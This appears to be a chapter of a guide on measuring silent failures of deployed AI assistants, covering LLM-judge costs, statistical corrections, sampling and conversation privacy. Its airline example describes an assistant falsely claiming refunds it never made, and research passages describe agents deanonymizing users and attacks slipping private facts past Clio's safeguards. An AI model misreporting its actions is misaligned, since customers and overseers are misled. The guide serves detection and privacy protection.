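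Manual review can measure a failure rate if reviewers label a random sample pass or fail. Casual reading typically gives only qualitative signals, which Anthropic says of manual review in general. Anthropic also says that user feedback skews toward severe issues, but it probably skews at least as much toward noticeable ones.

The hamel.dev guide by Husain and Shankar differs from Anthropic's advice on when to write automatic checks. Anthropic recommends writing them before an agent can pass them, to define what it should do. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, and prefer to write checks for failures that people have found by reading transcripts. In practice the two approaches are closer, since Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and Husain and Shankar accept early checks for fixed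 rules such as "never mention competitors". For silent failures, reading transcripts first makes more sense, because a check written in advance covers only failures that someone has imagined.

They also disagree about how much people should read. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once an LLM judge is robust. Husain and Shankar report spending 60–80% of their projects' development time on error analysis and evaluation. They warn against outsourcing the reading to save money, because outsiders don't know the product.

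### What a reading and a judgment cost

Husain and Shankar suggest spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs, or 36 to 90 seconds each. A reader who also has to look up the fee table and the booking needs longer. The estimates here are based on three minutes per transcript and a staff cost of $40 an hour, so each reading costs $2.

Suppose an LLM judge receives 4,000 tokens of conversation and tool results plus 2,000 tokens of definitions and policy, and outputs a 300-token verdict. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of November 2026, and from a separate OpenAI price list for GPT-6 Luna.

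| Who judges | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per conversation | Cost of 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00075 | $75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.015 | $1,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.03 | $3,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.06 | $6,000 |
| A person | | $2 | $200,000 |

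Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, which suit a review that can wait overnight. Having the judge write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict multiplies every model's cost by about 2.3. Long agent runs cost far more than chats. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Haiku 5.5 prompts over 100,000 tokens, so a 150,000-token run costs about 7.6 cents, a hundred times as much as the short conversation.

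Paying people to label examples costs more than running the judge. Husain and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each failure type, with 100 to 200 labelled examples to develop and test it. At $2 a label, that is $200 to $400 per failure type, several times the cost of judging 100,000 conversations with the cheapest model.

Reading the flagged conversations costs even more. The classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 5,750 of 100,000 conversations, most of them false alarms. Reading them all would take about 288 hours and cost $11,500. A more expensive judge can therefore save money if it raises fewer false alarms. At batch prices, switching from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2 adds about $2,960. If staff read every flagged conversation, the switch pays for itself once it prevents 1,480 false alarms, which requires raising specificity from 95% to 96.5%.

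Reviewing user reports costs very little by comparison. In the airline example, customers filed 10 reports of real failures and about 50 complaints about sound answers, and reading all 60 conversations costs $120. That figure doesn't include the harm to the customers who found the failures.

### Correcting the classifier's count

An operator that only wants to know the failure rate doesn't have to read every flag. The flagged conversations consist of real failures that the classifier caught and sound conversations that it flagged by mistake:

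flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the airline,

(0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1%

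*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the same formula with the false-alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity. In that form, the calculation starts by subtracting 5 points of expected false alarms from the flagged rate of 5.75%. Only 0.75 points remain, so a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect:

| Specificity | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
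| 96% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 94% | −0.3% |

A negative rate is impossible. At 94% specificity, the classifier would flag about 6,000 of 100,000 conversations even if none had failed, which is more than the 5,750 it did flag. The airline could conclude only that failures are too rare for this classifier to measure. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only to about 1.2%.

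The airline has to estimate specificity from a *calibration set*, a group of conversations that both a person and the classifier have labelled. If the classifier flags 20 of 400 sound conversations, its estimated specificity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 97%. The failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 4%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. It also suggests labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide how many good and bad examples to label. The airline should use nearly all of its calibration labels on sound conversations, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity.

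*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers. The model judged whether the two items in each pair were similar. In the calibration set, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. To include this uncertainty in their interval, the researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times, randomly varying the sensitivity, specificity and papers.

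### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from a model's predictions for a large dataset, then use a small set of trusted labels to measure how far off the predictions are on average. For a failure rate, the calculation is

estimate = flagged rate overall − (flagged rate in the sample − failure rate in the sample)

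Suppose the airline's staff read 500 random conversations and find 5 failures, and the classifier flagged 29 of the same 500. The classifier overstates the rate by 5.8% − 1.0% = 4.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 5.75% − 4.8% = 0.95%. The same subtraction works for averages of scores or prices, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to medians and regressions.

The method gives valid results only under certain conditions, which Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out:

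1. The labelled conversations are a random sample of those the estimate covers. If readers skip the conversations that are hardest to judge, and those fail more often, even the readings alone give a biased rate.
2. Nobody used the labelled conversations to develop the classifier. If staff adjusted the judge's prompt on the same 500, it will make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, and the interval will be too narrow.
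3. The information that the classifier needs is available for every conversation.

The classifier can be poor without making the estimate biased, but it can make it less precise. These are approximate 95% margins of error for the airline, with 500 random readings and a true failure rate of 1%:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±2.6 percentage points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 |
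| The 500 readings alone, without the classifier | ±0.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±0.8 |

For two of these methods, the airline would do better to ignore the classifier. With failures this rare, the false alarms add more noise than the extra data removes. The tuned version reduces the classifier's influence by a factor λ:

estimate = failure rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

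The best λ here is about 0.14. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ and, with a suitable λ, at least as precise as one from the labels alone. The gain depends on the classifier. If its specificity were 99.2%, the margin would fall to about ±0.7.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula in large random samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer the formula because calibration sets are often old or deliberately full of failures. If half of the labelled conversations are failures, prediction-powered inference gives a biased rate, but the formula doesn't as long as the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled and unlabelled conversations.

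*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail when a judge's error rates differ between models. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge's value was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In one of the subjects tested, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

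The airline could make this mistake when it upgrades its assistant. Suppose the failure rate stays at 1%, but the new model's style lowers the classifier's specificity to 94%. The flagged rate rises to 6.74%, and the formula with the old calibration gives an estimated failure rate of 2.3%. The airline would conclude that failures had more than doubled. It should label a fresh random sample after each upgrade, and it can then use the tuned method.

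### Dividing 500 readings

The 500 readings described so far were a random sample. Staff can also use the classifier to decide what to read, taking some conversations from the 5,750 it flagged and some from the 94,250 it didn't. About 14% of the flagged conversations are real failures, so reading them is a much faster way to find examples to fix. But reading them gives no information about the failures the classifier missed.

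Suppose staff read 400 flagged conversations and 100 unflagged ones, and none of the 100 fails. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the unflagged conversations could still be failures:

94,250 × 3/100 ≈ 2,800

The classifier caught about 800 failures, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 22% to 100%. Other splits give different limits:

| Flagged read | Unflagged read | Failures staff can expect to find among the flagged | Missed failures still possible if no unflagged conversation fails |
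|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 70 | No limit |
| 400 | 100 | 56 | 2,800 |
| 250 | 250 | 35 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 400 | 14 | 700 |

The best split for estimating the total number of failures is roughly 150 flagged and 350 unflagged transcripts. Weighting each group by its size gives a margin of error of about ±0.55 percentage points. A purely random sample would need more than 1,200 transcripts to match that. In this example, the classifier is more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for adjusting the estimate afterwards.

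Even so, the number of missed failures remains uncertain. The true number is 200 among the 94,250 unflagged transcripts, or about one in 470. A random sample of 400 has a 43% chance of containing none of them. If it contains exactly one, the estimate is about 240 missed failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 1,300. Reading more transcripts improves the estimate slowly. At $2 each, reading 1,400 unflagged transcripts would cost $2,800 and find about three failures.

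The airline can adjust the split between flagged and unflagged conversations to suit its needs. After a new release, it may want to read mostly flagged ones, to find and fix problems quickly. Before reporting a failure rate, it needs to read more unflagged ones. These 100,000 conversations arrive over ten weeks, so 500 readings spread over that time take two and a half hours a week and cost $100. Husain and Shankar recommend a similar amount, with at least 100 fresh transcripts in each cycle of two to four weeks and 10 to 20 a week in between.

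### Checking the outcome instead

Some failures don't require a reader or a judge. Just as a program can check flight changes against bookings, it can check refunds against payment records. It looks for conversations in which the assistant claimed a refund or called the refund tool, and allows a few days for the payment to go through. For a $90 refund, the possible results include:

| Assistant's claim | Payment record | Likely explanation |
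|---|---|---|
| $90 refunded | $90 refunded | The claim is true |
| $90 refunded | No refund | False success |
| $90 refunded | $40 refunded | Wrong amount in the claim or the payment |
| None | $90 refunded | The assistant didn't mention the refund, or a staff member issued it |

The last row is a reason to start from payment records as well as conversations. Anthropic's example test for a refund agent combines several kinds of evidence. It checks that the refund has the status "processed", that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the refund was at most $100. An LLM judge assesses only the parts that need judgment, such as whether the agent showed empathy.

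Husain and Shankar point out that conditions code can check directly need no human labels. The refund check also covers every claim it finds, so its count has no sampling error. It can still miss claims in unexpected wording, such as "the money is on its way", if the assistant never called the refund tool.

If an engineer paid $100 an hour takes two days to build the program, it costs $1,600, as much as reading 800 conversations. If the assistant reports 200 refunds a week, the program becomes cheaper than reading those conversations after four weeks, and running it costs almost nothing. An LLM judge would cost only $3 a week at $0.015 per conversation, but it would also need the payment record, and once a program has fetched that, it can compare the two amounts without a judge.

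An outcome check therefore costs less than any review that could answer the same question, provided that the assistant performs the action often, the action leaves a record, and a key such as a booking number links the record to the conversation. If the assistant claims only ten refunds a week, a clerk can look them up by hand in about ten minutes, and the program would take more than four years to pay for itself.

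The outcome check can't show whether the customer was entitled to the refund. Adding the fare rules would settle simple cases, such as a refund after the 30-day window, but someone would still have to read the cases involving exceptions for illness or bereavement. If outcome checks cover refunds and flight changes, staff can use more of their 500 readings for those exceptions and for conversations in which the model only answers questions.

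## Privacy of the people whose conversations are reviewed

A person who reads a conversation may learn a great deal about the people in it, whereas a program that compares refunds with payment records exposes little. Suppose a customer writes, "Please move my Friday flight. My sister Elena starts chemotherapy in Porto on Monday." A reviewer who only wants to check the change fee also learns about Elena's illness and where she is having treatment. Elena has never seen the airline's privacy terms, even if the customer accepted them.

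### What people tell chatbots

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) looked for personal details in 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. WildChat's organisers had already tried to remove identifying details, but an automatic detector still found some in more than 70% of queries. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic that such detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Some conversations also included details about other people, such as a student's marks in a recommendation letter and the name of the other party to a deal in a business message.

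The 70% figure overstates the danger because it includes names of organisations and fictional characters, and because the detector mistook some code for web addresses. WildChat may also have attracted unusually sensitive requests.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. The median user had disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their history.

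### Identifying people without their names

Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which 1,057 of these users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, and had a model guess such facts from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The filter targeted other kinds of statement, so place names may have helped the model guess country. The guesses relied on stereotypes. The model misidentified half of the women as men and placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age group.

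A person's writing habits and choice of subjects can link one conversation to another, even though a country and a gender don't identify anyone. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous conversations to users whose earlier conversations were on file. They set the method to wrongly match at most 10% of users who weren't on file. It then correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in SWE-Chat, a set of coding conversations, and for up to 10% of WildChat users. Rewriting the text to hide names and style did little to prevent matching.

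The coding result covers only about 30 users, and programmers who return to the same project are probably easy to match. For WildChat, if half the users were on file, at least half of the method's matches would be wrong.

A match with earlier conversations reveals a name only if one is attached to them, but AI agents can also search for the name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an agent internet access and conversations from Anthropic Interviewer, a programme in which Claude interviews people. The agent identified participants with high precision, but this doesn't show that it could name most of them. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports one confirmed case, from a group of at most 12 possible users, in which an agent named a person from masked ChatGPT logs by combining a rough location, a job, a research topic and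 the timing of events.

Even when people consent to publication, their conversations still have to be anonymised. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that participants gave permission to share their conversations, but that removing all identifying details was very difficult. A remark about becoming an assistant professor in 2018, for example, is harder to replace with a placeholder than an address is. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) concludes that operators should limit who can access logs and how much the logs contain, instead of relying on redaction alone.

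### Who can read conversations

Providers let staff read conversations only for certain purposes. Anthropic tells users that its Trust and Safety team may review any Claude conversation flagged for violating its usage policy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that a small number of employees can also access conversations for limited purposes such as auditing safety systems. An answer that gives the wrong refund window doesn't violate the usage policy, so it doesn't trigger a policy review. Engineers can get access to a conversation when a user gives feedback on it, but silent failures produce no feedback. This limit on engineers' access slowed the diagnosis of Claude's problems in 2025.

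Other providers set different rules for reviewing and keeping conversations. In 2025, Google warned in its privacy notice for Gemini apps that human reviewers read some chats, and that it could keep those chats for up to three years even if the user deleted them. OpenAI kept the content of developers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse. It also offered approved customers *zero data retention*, which excluded that content from its abuse logs. Anthropic changed its consumer terms that year to keep conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for up to 30 days otherwise.

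Each of these rules leaves some conversations unread, and they may differ from the ones that staff can read.

| Rule | Conversations that staff can't review | Why their failures may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read only reported or flagged conversations | Those with no report and no flag | Silent failures are concentrated here |
| Users can opt out | Those of people who opted out | They may discuss more sensitive matters |
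| The provider deletes conversations after 30 days | Older ones | Some errors surface later, such as a wrong baggage rule for a flight three months away |
| The provider keeps nothing for certain businesses | Perhaps those of hospitals, banks and law firms | The tasks are specialised and mistakes may cost more |

Suppose the airline can read only the 20% of conversations whose customers agreed to review. The failure rate is 1% among those and 3% among the rest, perhaps because people with complicated medical or family requests tend to refuse. The overall rate is then

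0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.6%

Reading more of the available 20% would make the 1% estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. The airline could correct for differences it can measure, such as the type of request, but not for a difference that exists only in the text it can't read.

A zero-retention business contract affects the provider more than the airline. The airline can still keep transcripts on its own systems, but the provider can't compare the airline's failures with those of other customers.

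### How Clio summarises conversations

Some providers analyse conversations without having people read them. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, does this in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. An algorithm groups similar answers into clusters.
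3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and the final summaries contained none. The counts came from a language model that had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. The whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

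These steps can also remove the evidence of a failure. If the airline's assistant quotes the old 60-day refund window, the answer to "What did the customer want?" might be "To find out whether a ticket is refundable", which leaves out the wrong number before the clustering starts. The airline could instead give the model the current policy and ask whether each reply conflicts with it. Staff might then learn that the model flagged 300 replies, but they couldn't open one to check whether it was right.

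Anthropic ran into this problem when it let outside researchers use the tool in 2026. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations and received only the summaries and counts. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and the mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations.

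Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, even where the assistant behaved well. This matters especially for counting failures. The appendix recommends allowing "nothing notable" as an answer. To check such answers, someone has to read at least a few conversations. Anthropic's staff did this in 2024, when they compared 200 conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

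### How strong the protection is

Clio's heuristic privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and showed that an outsider can sometimes get private facts past every layer of protection. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks on the summaries from the 2026 studies and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't properly consider attackers who add their own conversations. Kairouz also helped develop Urania, a rival system from Google, but the criticism is reasonable because an audit of finished summaries can't test what happens when someone manipulates the input.

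Anthropic's main response to the audit is to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will hide more rare failures. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, a failure that affects 1 conversation in 10,000 appears about 25 times, so the system discards it even if all 25 end up in the same cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

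When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for misuse, they turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised employees can trace results back to individual accounts. A provider could similarly relax these protections to find dangerous wrong answers, but it would have to persuade users that the benefit justified the loss of privacy.

### The privacy budget

*Differential privacy* replaces Clio's instructions to a model with a mathematical limit. It requires that the published result be almost as likely whether or not any one conversation is in the data. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one conversation, and S is any set of possible results, then a method M must satisfy

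Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and δ is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails. With ε = 0.1, including one conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and with ε = 5 it is 148 times. Each new question about the same conversations uses some of the budget, so ten questions at ε = 0.5 each use a total of 5.

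To meet the limit, the software adds random noise to its counts. It also has to hide small categories, because a category that only one customer's conversation could have created would reveal that the conversation exists. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, give a formula for the smallest noisy count that may appear:

threshold = 1 + σ × z

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z depends on δ. If σ is 10 and δ is one in a million, z is about 4.75 and the threshold is about 49. The airline could reliably detect a failure that occurred 100 times, but one that occurred 25 times would have less than a 1% chance of appearing. If the airline divided the same budget among ten questions, the noise would roughly triple and the threshold would rise to about 165. The failure that occurred 100 times would then have about a 2% chance of appearing.

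*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the first system to apply differential privacy to such summaries from start to finish, and shows how much detail this can remove. It compares the system's summaries with those of a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. In the results below, the total budget is the sum of the privacy budgets for all stages, and coverage is the share of topics that also appeared in the private summaries.

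| Privacy setting | Total budget ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. The test couldn't show which topics had disappeared. An LLM judge preferred the private summaries in 62–70% of comparisons, so readers might not notice that anything was missing.

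Even the high setting gives a fairly weak formal guarantee, although actual leaks may be much smaller than it allows. Urania also protects individual conversations rather than people, so for a customer with 20 conversations, the limit on what the results can reveal is 20 times as loose (a budget of 100 instead of 5). Google has since used Urania to study image generation, where access to users' images is especially restricted, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026).

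SHIP tries to recover some of the lost detail. It first finds the categories that are common enough to pass the threshold, then uses a model to generate others from general knowledge. It then produces an artificial table with similar statistics to the real data, which analysts can query repeatedly without using more of the privacy budget. On WildChat, SHIP's answers to factual questions were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier method. The gain is limited for silent failures, because a model can generate "outdated refund window" as a category but is unlikely to generate one for a failure nobody has imagined.

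### Legal duties in opposite directions

European data protection law requires *data minimisation*, meaning that a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. It must also delete the data or make it anonymous when that purpose ends. An airline would struggle to justify keeping every transcript indefinitely in case it wants to investigate something later. Keeping a random sample of 500 until staff have read it and fixed the problems is easier to defend.

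These rules don't apply to truly anonymous data. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, cited in Anthropic's appendix, treat data as anonymous only if nobody can single out a person in it, link it to information about that person held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about them. The experiments on matching and inference suggest that most transcripts with only the names removed would fail these tests.

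The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to record events automatically. The companies that run these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, subject to data protection law, and providers must monitor how their systems perform after release. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An assistant that answers questions about refunds probably isn't high-risk, and even for high-risk systems, the event logs need not contain the full text of conversations.

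Courts can override a company's deletion schedule. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. The users weren't parties to the case. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as warning in 2025 that if a lawsuit concerned someone's most sensitive chats, "we could be required to produce that".

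Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs. They also claim that OpenAI made the data it handed over unusable for analysis, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик по иску*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. In early November the publishers were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Whatever the court decides, an operator that stores transcripts for quality review should assume that a court may demand them.

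### The case against review and the case for it

Critics can reasonably call it surveillance to review conversations without specific consent. People write to chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages partly because no person seems to be listening. Few of them read the terms of service, and the people they write about never get a choice. The operator may also use the transcripts for other purposes, such as advertising. Automated analysis doesn't fully answer the surveillance objection, since a model still reads every conversation and the operator chooses what it looks for. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find a system like Clio invasive even if it never reveals their identity.

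But if nobody reviews conversations, wrong answers will go on harming the users who believe them. The customer who trusted the 60-day refund window won't report it, and the next hundred customers will get the same answer. A wrong answer about a medicine dose could do far more harm. Relying on user reports also favours people who know enough to notice errors. A promise never to read conversations therefore protects people's secrets but may leave them with a product that is worse in ways they can't detect.

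The strength of each argument depends on what users expect and how serious the failures are. Customers who write to an airline about a booking probably expect its staff to see the message, as they would with an email, but someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't expect anyone to read it. Reading a small random sample of airline conversations seems justified if customers get a clear notice and a way to opt out. Before anyone reads conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, its operator should have to show that outcome checks and automated summaries can't answer the reviewers' question.

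### Four compromises

*Consented panels* consist of people who agree to let researchers read their conversations. Zaman and Garimella's volunteers were paid to donate their full histories. Anthropic asks some Claude users for interviews and may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Panels suit close study because researchers can ask what a user meant, which a transcript may not show. They are less suitable for estimating failure rates, since volunteers may not be typical users and may avoid sensitive subjects while taking part. Their consent also doesn't cover the relatives and colleagues they mention.

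*Synthetic replays* use invented customers. After learning that some replies conflict with the refund policy, the airline can write 50 questions from fictional people who bought tickets between 31 and 60 days ago, then run them through the assistant. This reproduces a known failure without exposing real customers, but it is poor at finding new failures because the invented customers ask only what the writer thought of.

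Redaction protects customers from casual curiosity and reduces the damage if someone steals the logs, but it can also destroy evidence that reviewers need. If software replaces both the purchase date and the date of the conversation with "[DATE]", a reviewer can't tell that the ticket was 45 days old. Shifting all dates in a conversation by the same number of days keeps the interval. However, the shifted dates no longer identify which version of the policy applied, so the reviewer needs that version alongside the transcript.

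*Review on the customer's own systems* keeps conversations where they are already stored. A hospital that buys an assistant could run a log classifier on its own computers and send the provider only the number of failures of each type. The provider could see from these counts that, for example, false successes had doubled after an update, but it would need an example to find the cause. Hospital staff could write a fictional version of a failed conversation and check that the assistant still fails on it before sending it. Patients would still have to trust the hospital, which already holds their records, but the provider would not read about their illnesses.
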